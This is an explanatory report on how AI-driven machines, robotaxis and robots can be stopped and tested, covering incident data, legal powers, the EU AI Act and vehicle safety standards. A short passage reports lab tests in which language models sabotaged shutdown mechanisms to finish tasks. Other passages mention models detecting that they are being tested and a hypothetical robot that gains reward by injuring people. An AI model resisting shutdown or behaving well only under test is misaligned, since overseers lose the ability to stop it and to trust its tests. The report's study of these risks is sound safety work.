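Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, nobody could at the time, either because engineers had not yet built the technical means or because the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make someone else use them.

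Overall, the problem looks mainly legal, since legal authority was missing in 506 of these incidents and technology in 126. But for physical harm and for autonomous systems, technology was missing more often than legal authority. The last row of the table covers every kind of harm, so it overlaps with the others.

| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
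| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. In one of the cases of physical harm, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016, killing the car's driver. The car's cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky. Only the car itself could have reacted fast enough to save the driver, although a regulator could have had Autopilot switched off in other Teslas afterwards.

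Stops were nevertheless more common with autonomous systems, at 32% of incidents compared with 18% for tools with no autonomy. Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Robotaxis may also be easier to stop, because one company runs the whole fleet and often needs a permit.

The classifications are less reliable than the totals suggest. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two coders who nearly always answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez resolved the disagreements with a procedure set in advance, which included personally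 reviewing contested incidents that involved physical harm or autonomous systems. The two models can also make the same mistake. A recheck of 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, led to five changes.

The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one rule. Coders had to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those cases as technical would have reduced the legal share from 80% to 41%. The result for cars and robots doesn't depend on this rule, but it comes from a few dozen incidents and a comparison that Perez had not planned.

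### Who has the authority to stop a machine?

The company that runs a machine can usually stop it fastest. Waymo halted its freeway trips within a day of the May 2026 incidents, before any authority had acted. It could do so because it runs the cars as a single fleet and keeps them connected. But a companion robot belongs to its user and may be offline. Its maker can switch off an online service but can't make anyone return a robot with a dangerous battery.

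Government agencies can act against a company's wishes, but at very different speeds. An agency that issues permits is in the strongest position because it can suspend them, as California's DMV did with Cruise. NHTSA issues no permits for driving, so it must rely on investigations and recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers most household goods in the United States, can order a company to stop selling a dangerous product and recall it, but generally only after a hearing. If a robot's battery catches fire, the quickest route is usually a recall that the manufacturer agrees to.

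Perez notes that a U.S. federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to petition a judge. But the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit isn't practicable. Such an order would be a good model for an AI system with an unexplained fault, because it starts quickly and has a deadline.

Courts can order a stop, and they can also cancel one ordered by an agency. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with much the same effect. A robotaxi company could object to a fleet-wide suspension on the same grounds, but the regulator would have a better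 answer because the cars share their software.

Stopping an AI system for good means deleting every copy of its model, which an outsider can't easily confirm. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order therefore relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum that it had done so.

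In June 2026, the US government stopped two AI models without a settled legal process. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez reports that the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Anthropic then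 trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The end of this stop is a better example to follow than its start, because access returned only after the government had checked a specific repair.

### What does the EU's stop-button rule cover?

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require a way to stop an AI system while it is running. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. As Perez points out, the Act also gives no public authority the power to press the button.

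If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Article 26 requires a deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. This safeguard is weak if the deployer depends on the provider for information. A care home, for example, may notice that a robot frightens residents, but it can't inspect the robot's software.

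Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days, and they must act themselves if the company doesn't. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are dangerous anyway. The Act's definition of "recall" is broader than the one in American car law because it includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Fifteen working days is three weeks, about as long as Cruise's cars kept running with a defect that had caused one of them to drag a woman along the street. An authority facing a defect like that should set a much shorter deadline.

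Most of the duties on companies don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament, obligations for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products as safety components. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, did not change. On Perez's reading, the authorities' powers under Article 82 have applied since then, but the authorities will have much less to enforce until the companies' duties begin.

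Even after 2028, the stop-button rule won't directly cover driverless cars or many robots. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the dates, some products, including road vehicles, follow their own sector's legislation and are mostly not directly subject to the AI Act. The same law moved machinery into that group to avoid overlapping rules, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The sector laws are supposed to adopt matching requirements later. Until they do, the health and safety requirements in the machinery rules still apply to AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EU machinery law has long required an emergency stop on most machines, so a robot with dangerous moving parts will still have one.

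For products that remain directly under the AI Act, the new law narrows the definition of a safety component to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that only assist the user or add convenience don't qualify. Software in a companion robot that is meant to detect a fall and call for help would probably meet the definition, but the robot's small talk probably wouldn't. This is a reasonable way to decide which features need the most testing, but it leaves out harm that a robot causes its user through conversation.

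### Why can cutting the power injure people?

On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. A locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But that locomotive had been supplying air to the train's brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the few hand brakes the engineer had set could no longer hold the train. It rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

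Whether a stop is safe depends on the machine. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. A simple stop, such as an escalator's red button, is usually safe at any moment, and anyone can see when to use it. A sequenced stop must follow a set order, as in a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas. A networked stop affects other machines. For example, a halted train blocks the one behind it. A distributed stop has to reach software that several companies run in different places.

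Even a simple stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. A small companion robot also needs an obvious off switch, and its user and visitors need to know where the switch is.

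Larger machines often need a sequenced stop. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

Another standard, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Category 0 suits a fan or a conveyor belt. But a robot arm that is lifting a patient may drop them if it loses power, unless brakes lock its joints. If the arm has trapped somebody's hand, locked joints may keep the hand trapped. The right stop therefore depends on what the machine is doing as well as how it is built.

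A walking robot is harder to stop safely because it needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power mid-stride, it falls. If it topples like a rigid post, its head hits the floor at √(3gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the robot's height. For a robot 1.5 metres tall, that is about 6.6 metres per second, or 15 mph. With limp joints it would crumple and land more slowly, but a 50-kilogram robot could still break an older person's hip.

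Category 2 would keep the robot balanced, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, and it won't help if the balancing software has failed. Category 1 is usually better, because the robot can crouch or sit down before it loses power. The crouch takes a second or two, so it should run on a simple controller separate from the software that went wrong. A robot with a wide, wheeled base largely avoids the problem because it can stand without power, which is a good reason to prefer wheels in a home unless the robot needs to climb stairs.

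### Where should a driverless car stop?

A driverless car needs a sequenced stop too. It should reach a minimal risk condition, and how it does that depends on where it is. On a quiet street, braking in the lane may be enough. On a freeway, a driver following at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 340 feet to stop. If that driver looks at a phone for two seconds first, the distance grows to about 530 feet. The safety of a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane depends on every driver behind it paying attention, so it should leave the lane if it can.

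But to reach the shoulder, the car has to see the next lane, predict the traffic and steer. If its cameras have just failed, trying this may be more dangerous than braking where it is. Moving can also be dangerous when the sensors work. The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. A car therefore needs several fallbacks and a reliable way to tell which it can still carry out.

A stop that is safe for one car can cause trouble when hundreds of cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that some waited too long and added to the congestion.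 Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 cars a minute ask for help, and few have to wait long. If a power cut raises the number to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute and reaches 200 after five minutes. Hiring more staff for such a rare event would be expensive. It would be better to let the cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out on their own when they are confident enough, and to keep new trips out of the affected area.

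Waymo's cars also jammed traffic in the city on the Fourth of July, so a power cut is probably not the only event to prepare for. These cars were not crashing, but a stalled car can block an ambulance.

Railways dealt with a similar problem in the nineteenth century. After a train stopped, someone still had to protect other people from it. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book from London's Metropolitan Railway that required the guard of a stopped train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile. The guard laid small explosive charges on the rail, which went off under the next train and warned its driver to stop. A robotaxi company has better tools, since it can steer its other cars away, tell the emergency services where the stopped one is and send somebody to move it.

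Passengers also need to be told what is happening. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them so. Someone in a robotaxi that has stopped on a freeway may also decide to get out, which could be more dangerous than whatever made the car stop. A remote worker should speak to the passengers immediately, but this is difficult if a power cut has stopped hundreds of cars.

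An authority that suspends a fleet of self-driving cars should say how the cars are to stop. In most cases they should finish their trips, accept no new ones and return to the depot. The US aviation regulator took a similar approach when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and let aircraft already in the air land. The cars should stop immediately only if continuing to drive is more dangerous than stopping hundreds of them wherever they are.

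### Can one switch stop everything?

A robotaxi company controls nearly every part of its service, but a social robot may depend on several companies, for example if it sends what it hears to another firm's language model. If that firm withdrew the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the robot could lose its speech overnight while its medication reminders kept going off. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system, from the model to the electricity supply. None of these interruptions would undo what the system has already done elsewhere, so unplugging the robot wouldn't cancel a message or an order that it had already sent.

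The maker of a robot like this should test before release what happens when each part stops. The reminders, for instance, should probably run on the robot, so that shutting off a dangerously faulty chatbot doesn't cause anyone to miss their medicine.

A distributed system might also resist its own shutdown. In laboratory tests that Perez cites, some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez identified only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 in the incident record, and one of them is doubtful. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. Cruise said that the car had moved to a safer place to stop, as engineers intend when a car seeks a minimal risk condition. A stop that doesn't depend on the faulty software is still better whether or not the system resists, because a crashed program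 can't respond to a stop command.

Perez proposes that equipment controlled by an AI agent should have a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. This suits a robot in a home, where the person in danger may be a visitor or a child. It is less suitable for the outside of a robotaxi. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, and a button on the street would tempt far more people. Passengers should have a button, but on a freeway it should direct the car to pull over rather than brake in its lane.

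### Does the red button come too late?

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human-robot interaction at Tufts University, think the attention to stopping AI systems is partly misplaced. In *The “big red button” is too late*, they argue that a stop button helps only after somebody has noticed the machine doing something wrong, and by then it may already have hurt someone. People who propose such buttons concentrate on keeping the machine from disabling them and say little about how anyone would know when to press one. Arnold and Scheutz would keep the button as a backup and put most of the effort into finding bad decisions earlier.

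The method tests the AI while the machine is in use. A layer of software beneath the AI, which the AI can't detect, copies it at an unpredictable moment. The original keeps working while the copy receives simulated sensor data that starts from the same scene. The simulation then presents the copy with a situation that has a known right answer. If the copy chooses well, the test ends and the original continues. If it chooses badly, a small, separate shutdown program takes control of the real machine, brings it to an orderly state and stops it. Such a program would also suit the walking robot, because its faulty software can't be relied on to make it crouch.

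Arnold and Scheutz imagine a rescue robot that earns credit for every injured person it reports and learns that it can earn more by injuring healthy people. A simulated encounter with a healthy person could expose this behaviour before the robot met a real one. They also imagine a self-driving car that learns to stop recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them slows it down.

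Their main point is clearly right for the first victim of a fast accident. The Cruise car dragged the woman for only about two seconds, too short a time for anyone watching remotely to understand what was happening and stop the car. A simulated crash with a person under the car could have revealed the defect without hurting anyone.

But a stop that comes too late for the first victim can still protect others, especially when a fleet's cars share a flaw. Simulation can't replace the ability to stop the cars, because engineers can only test situations that they or their scenario generator produce. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company had installed a remedy, so any tests the remedy had passed were not enough.

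Arnold and Scheutz admit that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, that the simulated scenes have to resemble the real ones closely enough, and that their design can't yet evaluate harm that builds up slowly or that several machines cause together. They would prefer a system whose rules engineers can inspect and verify directly. They offer the simulated tests for systems that nobody can fully inspect, which include most machines that learn from data.

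They go too far in claiming that it is easy to generate a moral problem together with its solution but hard to work out the solution, and that no amount of intelligence removes this difference. Even if that is true, a machine could pass by detecting that it is in a simulation and behaving well until it ends. Perez notes that language models in experiments often suspect they are being tested. This is a smaller worry for driving software, which has no obvious reason to look for signs of a test, though Volkswagen's engineers showed that people can program a car to do so.

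In their design, a failed test shuts the machine down completely, which is also too blunt for a fleet. If a robotaxi's copy mishandles a closed freeway lane in simulation, keeping the fleet off freeways would be enough. A failed test should start the same comparison as a real error, but before anyone has been hurt.

Constant testing is most useful for machines that change while people use them. If a robotaxi's software changes only with a new release, the company can run millions of simulated trips once, before the release, and the results apply to every car. But a companion robot that adapts to its owner may learn over six months that the owner dislikes interruptions, and become slower to ask whether they are all right. No test before the sale could have examined the robot in its changed state, so its maker would have to keep testing it or limit what it can learn.

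## What should be tested before a driverless car carries the public?

A driverless car changes mainly when its developer installs new software, so the developer can do most of the testing before the public rides in it. Different failures need different tests. Simulated trips can help check whether the car waits for school buses, but finding a leaking camera seal takes a water test.

### What happens when a part breaks?

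Some parts will inevitably fail, so hardware tests have to show that the car stays safe when they do. Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a hazard, such as brakes that don't respond. They rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could keep control (*Risk Management Core*, 2023). These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A human driver can often control a mild fault by steering or braking, but a driverless car has nobody to do this, so more of its hazards should end up at level D.

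At level D, random hardware failures that violate a given safety goal must occur less than 10⁻⁸ times an hour, or once in 100 million hours, according to Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a chipmaker's guide. The goal might be that the car can always brake. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 robotaxis and each drives 12 hours a day:

- Hours driven in a year: 4,000 × 12 × 365 ≈ 17.5 million
- Failures allowed in a year: 17.5 million × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.18

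That is about one failure every six years. At levels B and C the limit is ten times higher, which would allow nearly two a year. But the limit applies to each safety goal separately, so a fleet with ten level D goals could have nearly two failures a year and still meet every limit. The calculation covers only random failures, and a bad batch of parts, like Tesla's contactors, could produce far more.

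Texas Instruments (2020) lists two other targets for level D. At least 99% of the failure rate must come from faults that can't violate the safety goal by themselves, either because they are harmless or the car detects and handles them. The second target, 90%, limits faults that stay hidden until another part fails, such as a backup brake controller that has been broken for months. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a level C system should also be able to keep working with reduced functions under the standard, and a level D system should have an independent parallel system as well.

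These calculations are harder for a driverless car than for an ordinary one. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that a driverless car's computers are so much more powerful than traditional car controllers that many of the standard's detailed analyses become burdensome or impossible. Developers should therefore also introduce faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that connects real driving computers to a simulated road. The rig delays sensor data, shifts a sensor from its assumed position, or flips single bits inside the processors, and engineers watch how the errors spread.

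A car might crash in such a test for reasons unrelated to the fault. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) accounts for this by comparing results with and without the fault. Faults can also combine. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside a sensor. Most analyses under ISO 26262 consider only one or two failures at a time, according to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), although a system with several backups can fail through a longer chain of faults. The car should pass only if it keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition after each fault and each of the most likely combinations.

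### Did the update break anything?

Unlike hardware faults, which can appear at any time, software faults are present from the day of release. The basic check is a test for every requirement. For example, if the car must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, the tests should place the car behind the bus and facing it, at different distances. The release should fail if the car ever sets off early.

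Developers also replay recorded drives by feeding old camera, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) data to the new software. A replay quickly shows whether the new version still recognises everything the old one did. It is less useful for judging how the car drives, because recorded traffic can't react. If the new software brakes where the old version didn't, the recorded car behind will carry on straight through the braking car. To test what happens after that, the developer needs a simulation in which other vehicles respond.

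The developer should rerun all the old tests after every update, which engineers call regression testing. A standing set of school bus tests could have caught the error in Waymo's August 2025 release, provided the simulated bus stayed long enough for the software to wrongly conclude that the car was blocking it. The developer should also add a test to the set for each incident on the road, with variations in layout, light and traffic.

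### Which situations is the car not good enough for?

A car with sound hardware and correct code can still drive into a flood. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure. Engineers look for weaknesses in the car's perception or decision-making, and for the conditions that expose them.

One way to find dangerous situations is to ask what would happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025), a report from the American research institute SRI, describes this method. On a flooded road, the car might detect the water too late, misjudge its depth or miss it completely, and each possibility becomes a scenario to test. But the robotaxi that drove into floodwater in April 2026 had detected the water, so it would have passed a test of detection alone. Engineers also have to ask what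 happens if the car detects a hazard but responds wrongly.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) shows how to estimate risk from a list of scenarios. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often the car meets it by the chance of a crash and how severe the crash would be, then add up the results across the operating domain. Suppose another car cuts in once every 50 miles, and one cut-in in 10 million ends in a crash. That adds 2 crashes per billion miles. If the car meets a flooded road only once every 100,000 miles but crashes one time in 1,000, flooded roads add 10 crashes per billion miles, five times as many as cut-ins, before accounting for severity.

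The weakness of this method is that a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. Driving more miles, studying accident records, and asking road workers and police officers all help to find missing scenarios. A long list isn't good evidence unless the people who compiled it can show how they looked for them.

Machine learning adds another problem, because nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network recognises a flood. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in 2024 because the older standards weren't sufficient for AI. It covers the whole life of the AI component, and engineers use it alongside the other two standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes how engineers derive safety requirements for the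 network from what the car must do, the inputs it will receive and any weaknesses found in operation.

Those requirements determine what data the developer needs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) discusses two properties from the standard, completeness and independence. If a network must recognise standing water at night, a complete dataset includes enough flooded roads at night, both with and without street lamps. The test images should be independent of the training images. If both come from the same storm on the same street, the network may score well only because it has learned that street.

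### What can each stage of testing reveal?

Waymo has long used three basic kinds of test, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020): simulation, closed-course trials and driving on public roads. A staged release to the public is effectively a fourth kind. The table's last column suggests what a developer should show before moving to the next kind of test or enlarging a staged release.

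| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions in thousands of variations, including deadly ones | Sensor problems and situations nobody has modelled | Pass marks met for every group of scenarios |
| Closed course | How real sensors, brakes and tyres behave | The variety of real streets | Safe stops after injected faults, and results that match the simulation |
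| Supervised road driving | Situations nobody thought of | Rare events, and what the car would have done if the human hadn't taken over | Enough encounters with each difficult situation, and a simulated outcome for every takeover |
| Staged release | How the service works with no driver | Rare errors, while the fleet is small | Error rates per encounter no worse than predicted |

Whether driving software passes a simulated test depends on the standard it is compared with. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs candidate software through a set of conflicts and counts collisions and serious injuries. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, adds that other road users start these conflicts and that Waymo compares the result with a model of an unimpaired driver who is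 looking at the danger. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver.

If a developer measures a staged release in days, it gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to. Suppose a full fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a month, and a new release makes the cars pass 1 in 100 of them. If the developer first installs the release in 5% of the cars, those cars will meet about 100 buses in a month. The chance that they make no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the developer could easily conclude that the release was safe and install it everywhere. The developer should expand the release only after the cars have met enough stopped school buses, road closures and emergency vehicles. If these are too rare on the road, it should recreate them on a test track.

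### How did an Uber test car kill a pedestrian?

Supervised driving protects the public only if the supervisor is watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system had detected.

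| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
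| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at the software's limit as soon as the emergency was detected, it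 would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well the system would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, repeated the situation on a track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

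The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

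Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It seldom checked the cameras that filmed its operators, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Even so, its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber should have required evidence that one person could stay attentive alone before it removed the second, and it already had evidence that some couldn't.

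By then, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Those trips were weak evidence that the software could handle a pedestrian in the middle of the road, because an attentive operator would have taken over. Uber's operators reported meeting such pedestrians, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train people to watch for them. It could have used the same dummies to test the software.

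### What do companies owe the people they test on?

Jason Millar, who studies the ethics of engineering at the University of Ottawa, and the philosopher Caitlin Heppner argue that Uber was experimenting on people without the protections that patients get in a drug trial. Their 2023 paper, *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, proposes borrowing informed consent, the standard of care and adverse event reporting from medicine. They don't ask for randomised trials or the full rules of drug approval.

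Informed consent is the hardest of the three to apply. Millar and Heppner want people to know that they are part of an experiment, understand its purpose and risks, and have a real chance to opt out. Passengers can be informed and decline before booking a ride, but Herzberg could have opted out only by staying off the road. Taken literally, the principle would end testing on public streets, which Millar and Heppner don't seem to want. Approval by the city is a reasonable substitute only if the city can refuse. Warning signs on the cars would inform people without giving them much choice.

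The standard of care from medical research is a much more useful principle. Patients in a trial must normally get the best proven treatment, unless the evidence suggests the new one is at least as good. Uber replaced a working safety system with one that braked less hard and less readily. The Volvo tests suggest following this principle would probably have saved Herzberg's life or reduced her injuries. Following it wouldn't have been hard either. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The principle should also cover the human supervisor. A company that removes the second operator, or the last one, should first show that whatever replaces that person is at least as safe.

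Adverse event reporting would have helped only if it covered more than crashes. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the about 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those records were unlikely to make anyone suspect that the software kept losing track of a pedestrian's path. The 18 phone violations would have been a better warning, and so would a log of the times when operators had to brake for someone crossing the road. Millar and Heppner suggest stopping a test when harm passes an agreed threshold. The threshold should include near misses, so that a test can be stopped before anyone is injured.

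### How does Waymo decide that a release is ready?

Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a driverless car is ready for the public. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's own process, which uses twelve criteria, including hardware and software hazards, cybersecurity, simulated conflicts, predicted crash rates, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. One criterion tracks how often engineers discover new scenarios with a high risk of injury. If they keep finding many, the list of scenarios is probably far from complete.

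The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, then a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve it. The board can approve a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, require the software to be installed in stages, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another.

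A mileage cap is a simple way to limit the harm from a new release. At Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release would have fewer than one, on average, in its first million miles. A release ten times as dangerous would have about seven. Without a cap, a fleet that drives 17 million miles a month could have more than 100 in a month with that more dangerous release.

Waymo's process has two weaknesses. First, Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria but not the pass marks, which they say industry and regulators should agree on later. An outsider can see that Waymo measures compliance with traffic rules, sometimes as a success rate per encounter, but can't see what rate is good enough. Second, no criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say a single event can block a release, and has done so, but the decision rests on an overall judgment.

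The process Waymo published in May 2025 is sensible for weighing risks such as slightly harder braking against slightly fewer rear-end crashes. It is less suitable for errors that an operator can easily define and that could kill someone, because a good average elsewhere shouldn't make up for a failed test. Three months later, a Waymo release made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Developers should set fixed pass marks for a short list of behaviours, including responses to stopped school buses, closed lanes, emergency vehicles and a person under the car, and any failure should block the release.

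### Will the car stay out of a closed freeway lane?

A safety case explains why a car is safe by connecting that claim, step by step, to the evidence for it. Test results alone don't provide that explanation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to build a safety case. They have to identify and document hazards, and keep checking the case against what happens on the road. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so much depends on the quality of the argument.

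A developer might claim that its car will not enter a closed freeway lane. No evidence could show that the car will never do this, so the developer first has to make the claim measurable, for example by saying that the car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. That claim then depends on several smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car knows about planned closures before it arrives | Comparison of road authorities' closure lists with what the cars received |
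| It recognises other closures early enough to change lanes or stop | Track and supervised road tests with different cones, signs, police cars and lighting |
| It gives the closure priority over its other goals | Simulations in which a merging truck or slow traffic makes the closed lane look attractive |
| If it enters anyway, it slows down at once and the operator diverts other cars | Track trials with dummies, and drills with remote staff |
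| The public gets the same software that passed the tests | Version records and regression tests for every update |

At 65 mph, "early enough" means about 570 feet before the closure, if the car takes a second to react and then brakes smoothly to a stop at 0.3 g. A test that records whether the car recognised the cones, but not from what distance, doesn't support the second sub-claim.

Suppose the lists miss 5% of closures and the car fails to recognise 1% of those, which produces an error in 0.05% of all closures. Suppose also that in another 0.03% of all closures, the car recognises the closure but gives something else priority. If it avoids every other closure, the total error rate is 0.08%, or 8 in 10,000, and the claim holds.

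But many of the closures missing from the lists follow a crash, when there may be no cones yet and only a police car with its lights on. The missing closures are probably harder to recognise than typical ones. If the car fails to recognise 10% of them rather than 1%, the total rises to 0.53%, more than five times the limit. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because it defeats the argument even if every test result is correct. The developer can answer it only by testing recognition on the closures that the lists miss. Its cars would have to pass about 6,000 closures on the road to meet 300 of those, so it should stage most of the 300 on a track.

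The search for defeaters, or reasons the safety case might be wrong, works better when it includes people who didn't build the system. At Waymo, the team that produces the safety case is separate from the engineers responsible for the methods, although both work for the company.

### Can testing alone ever be enough?

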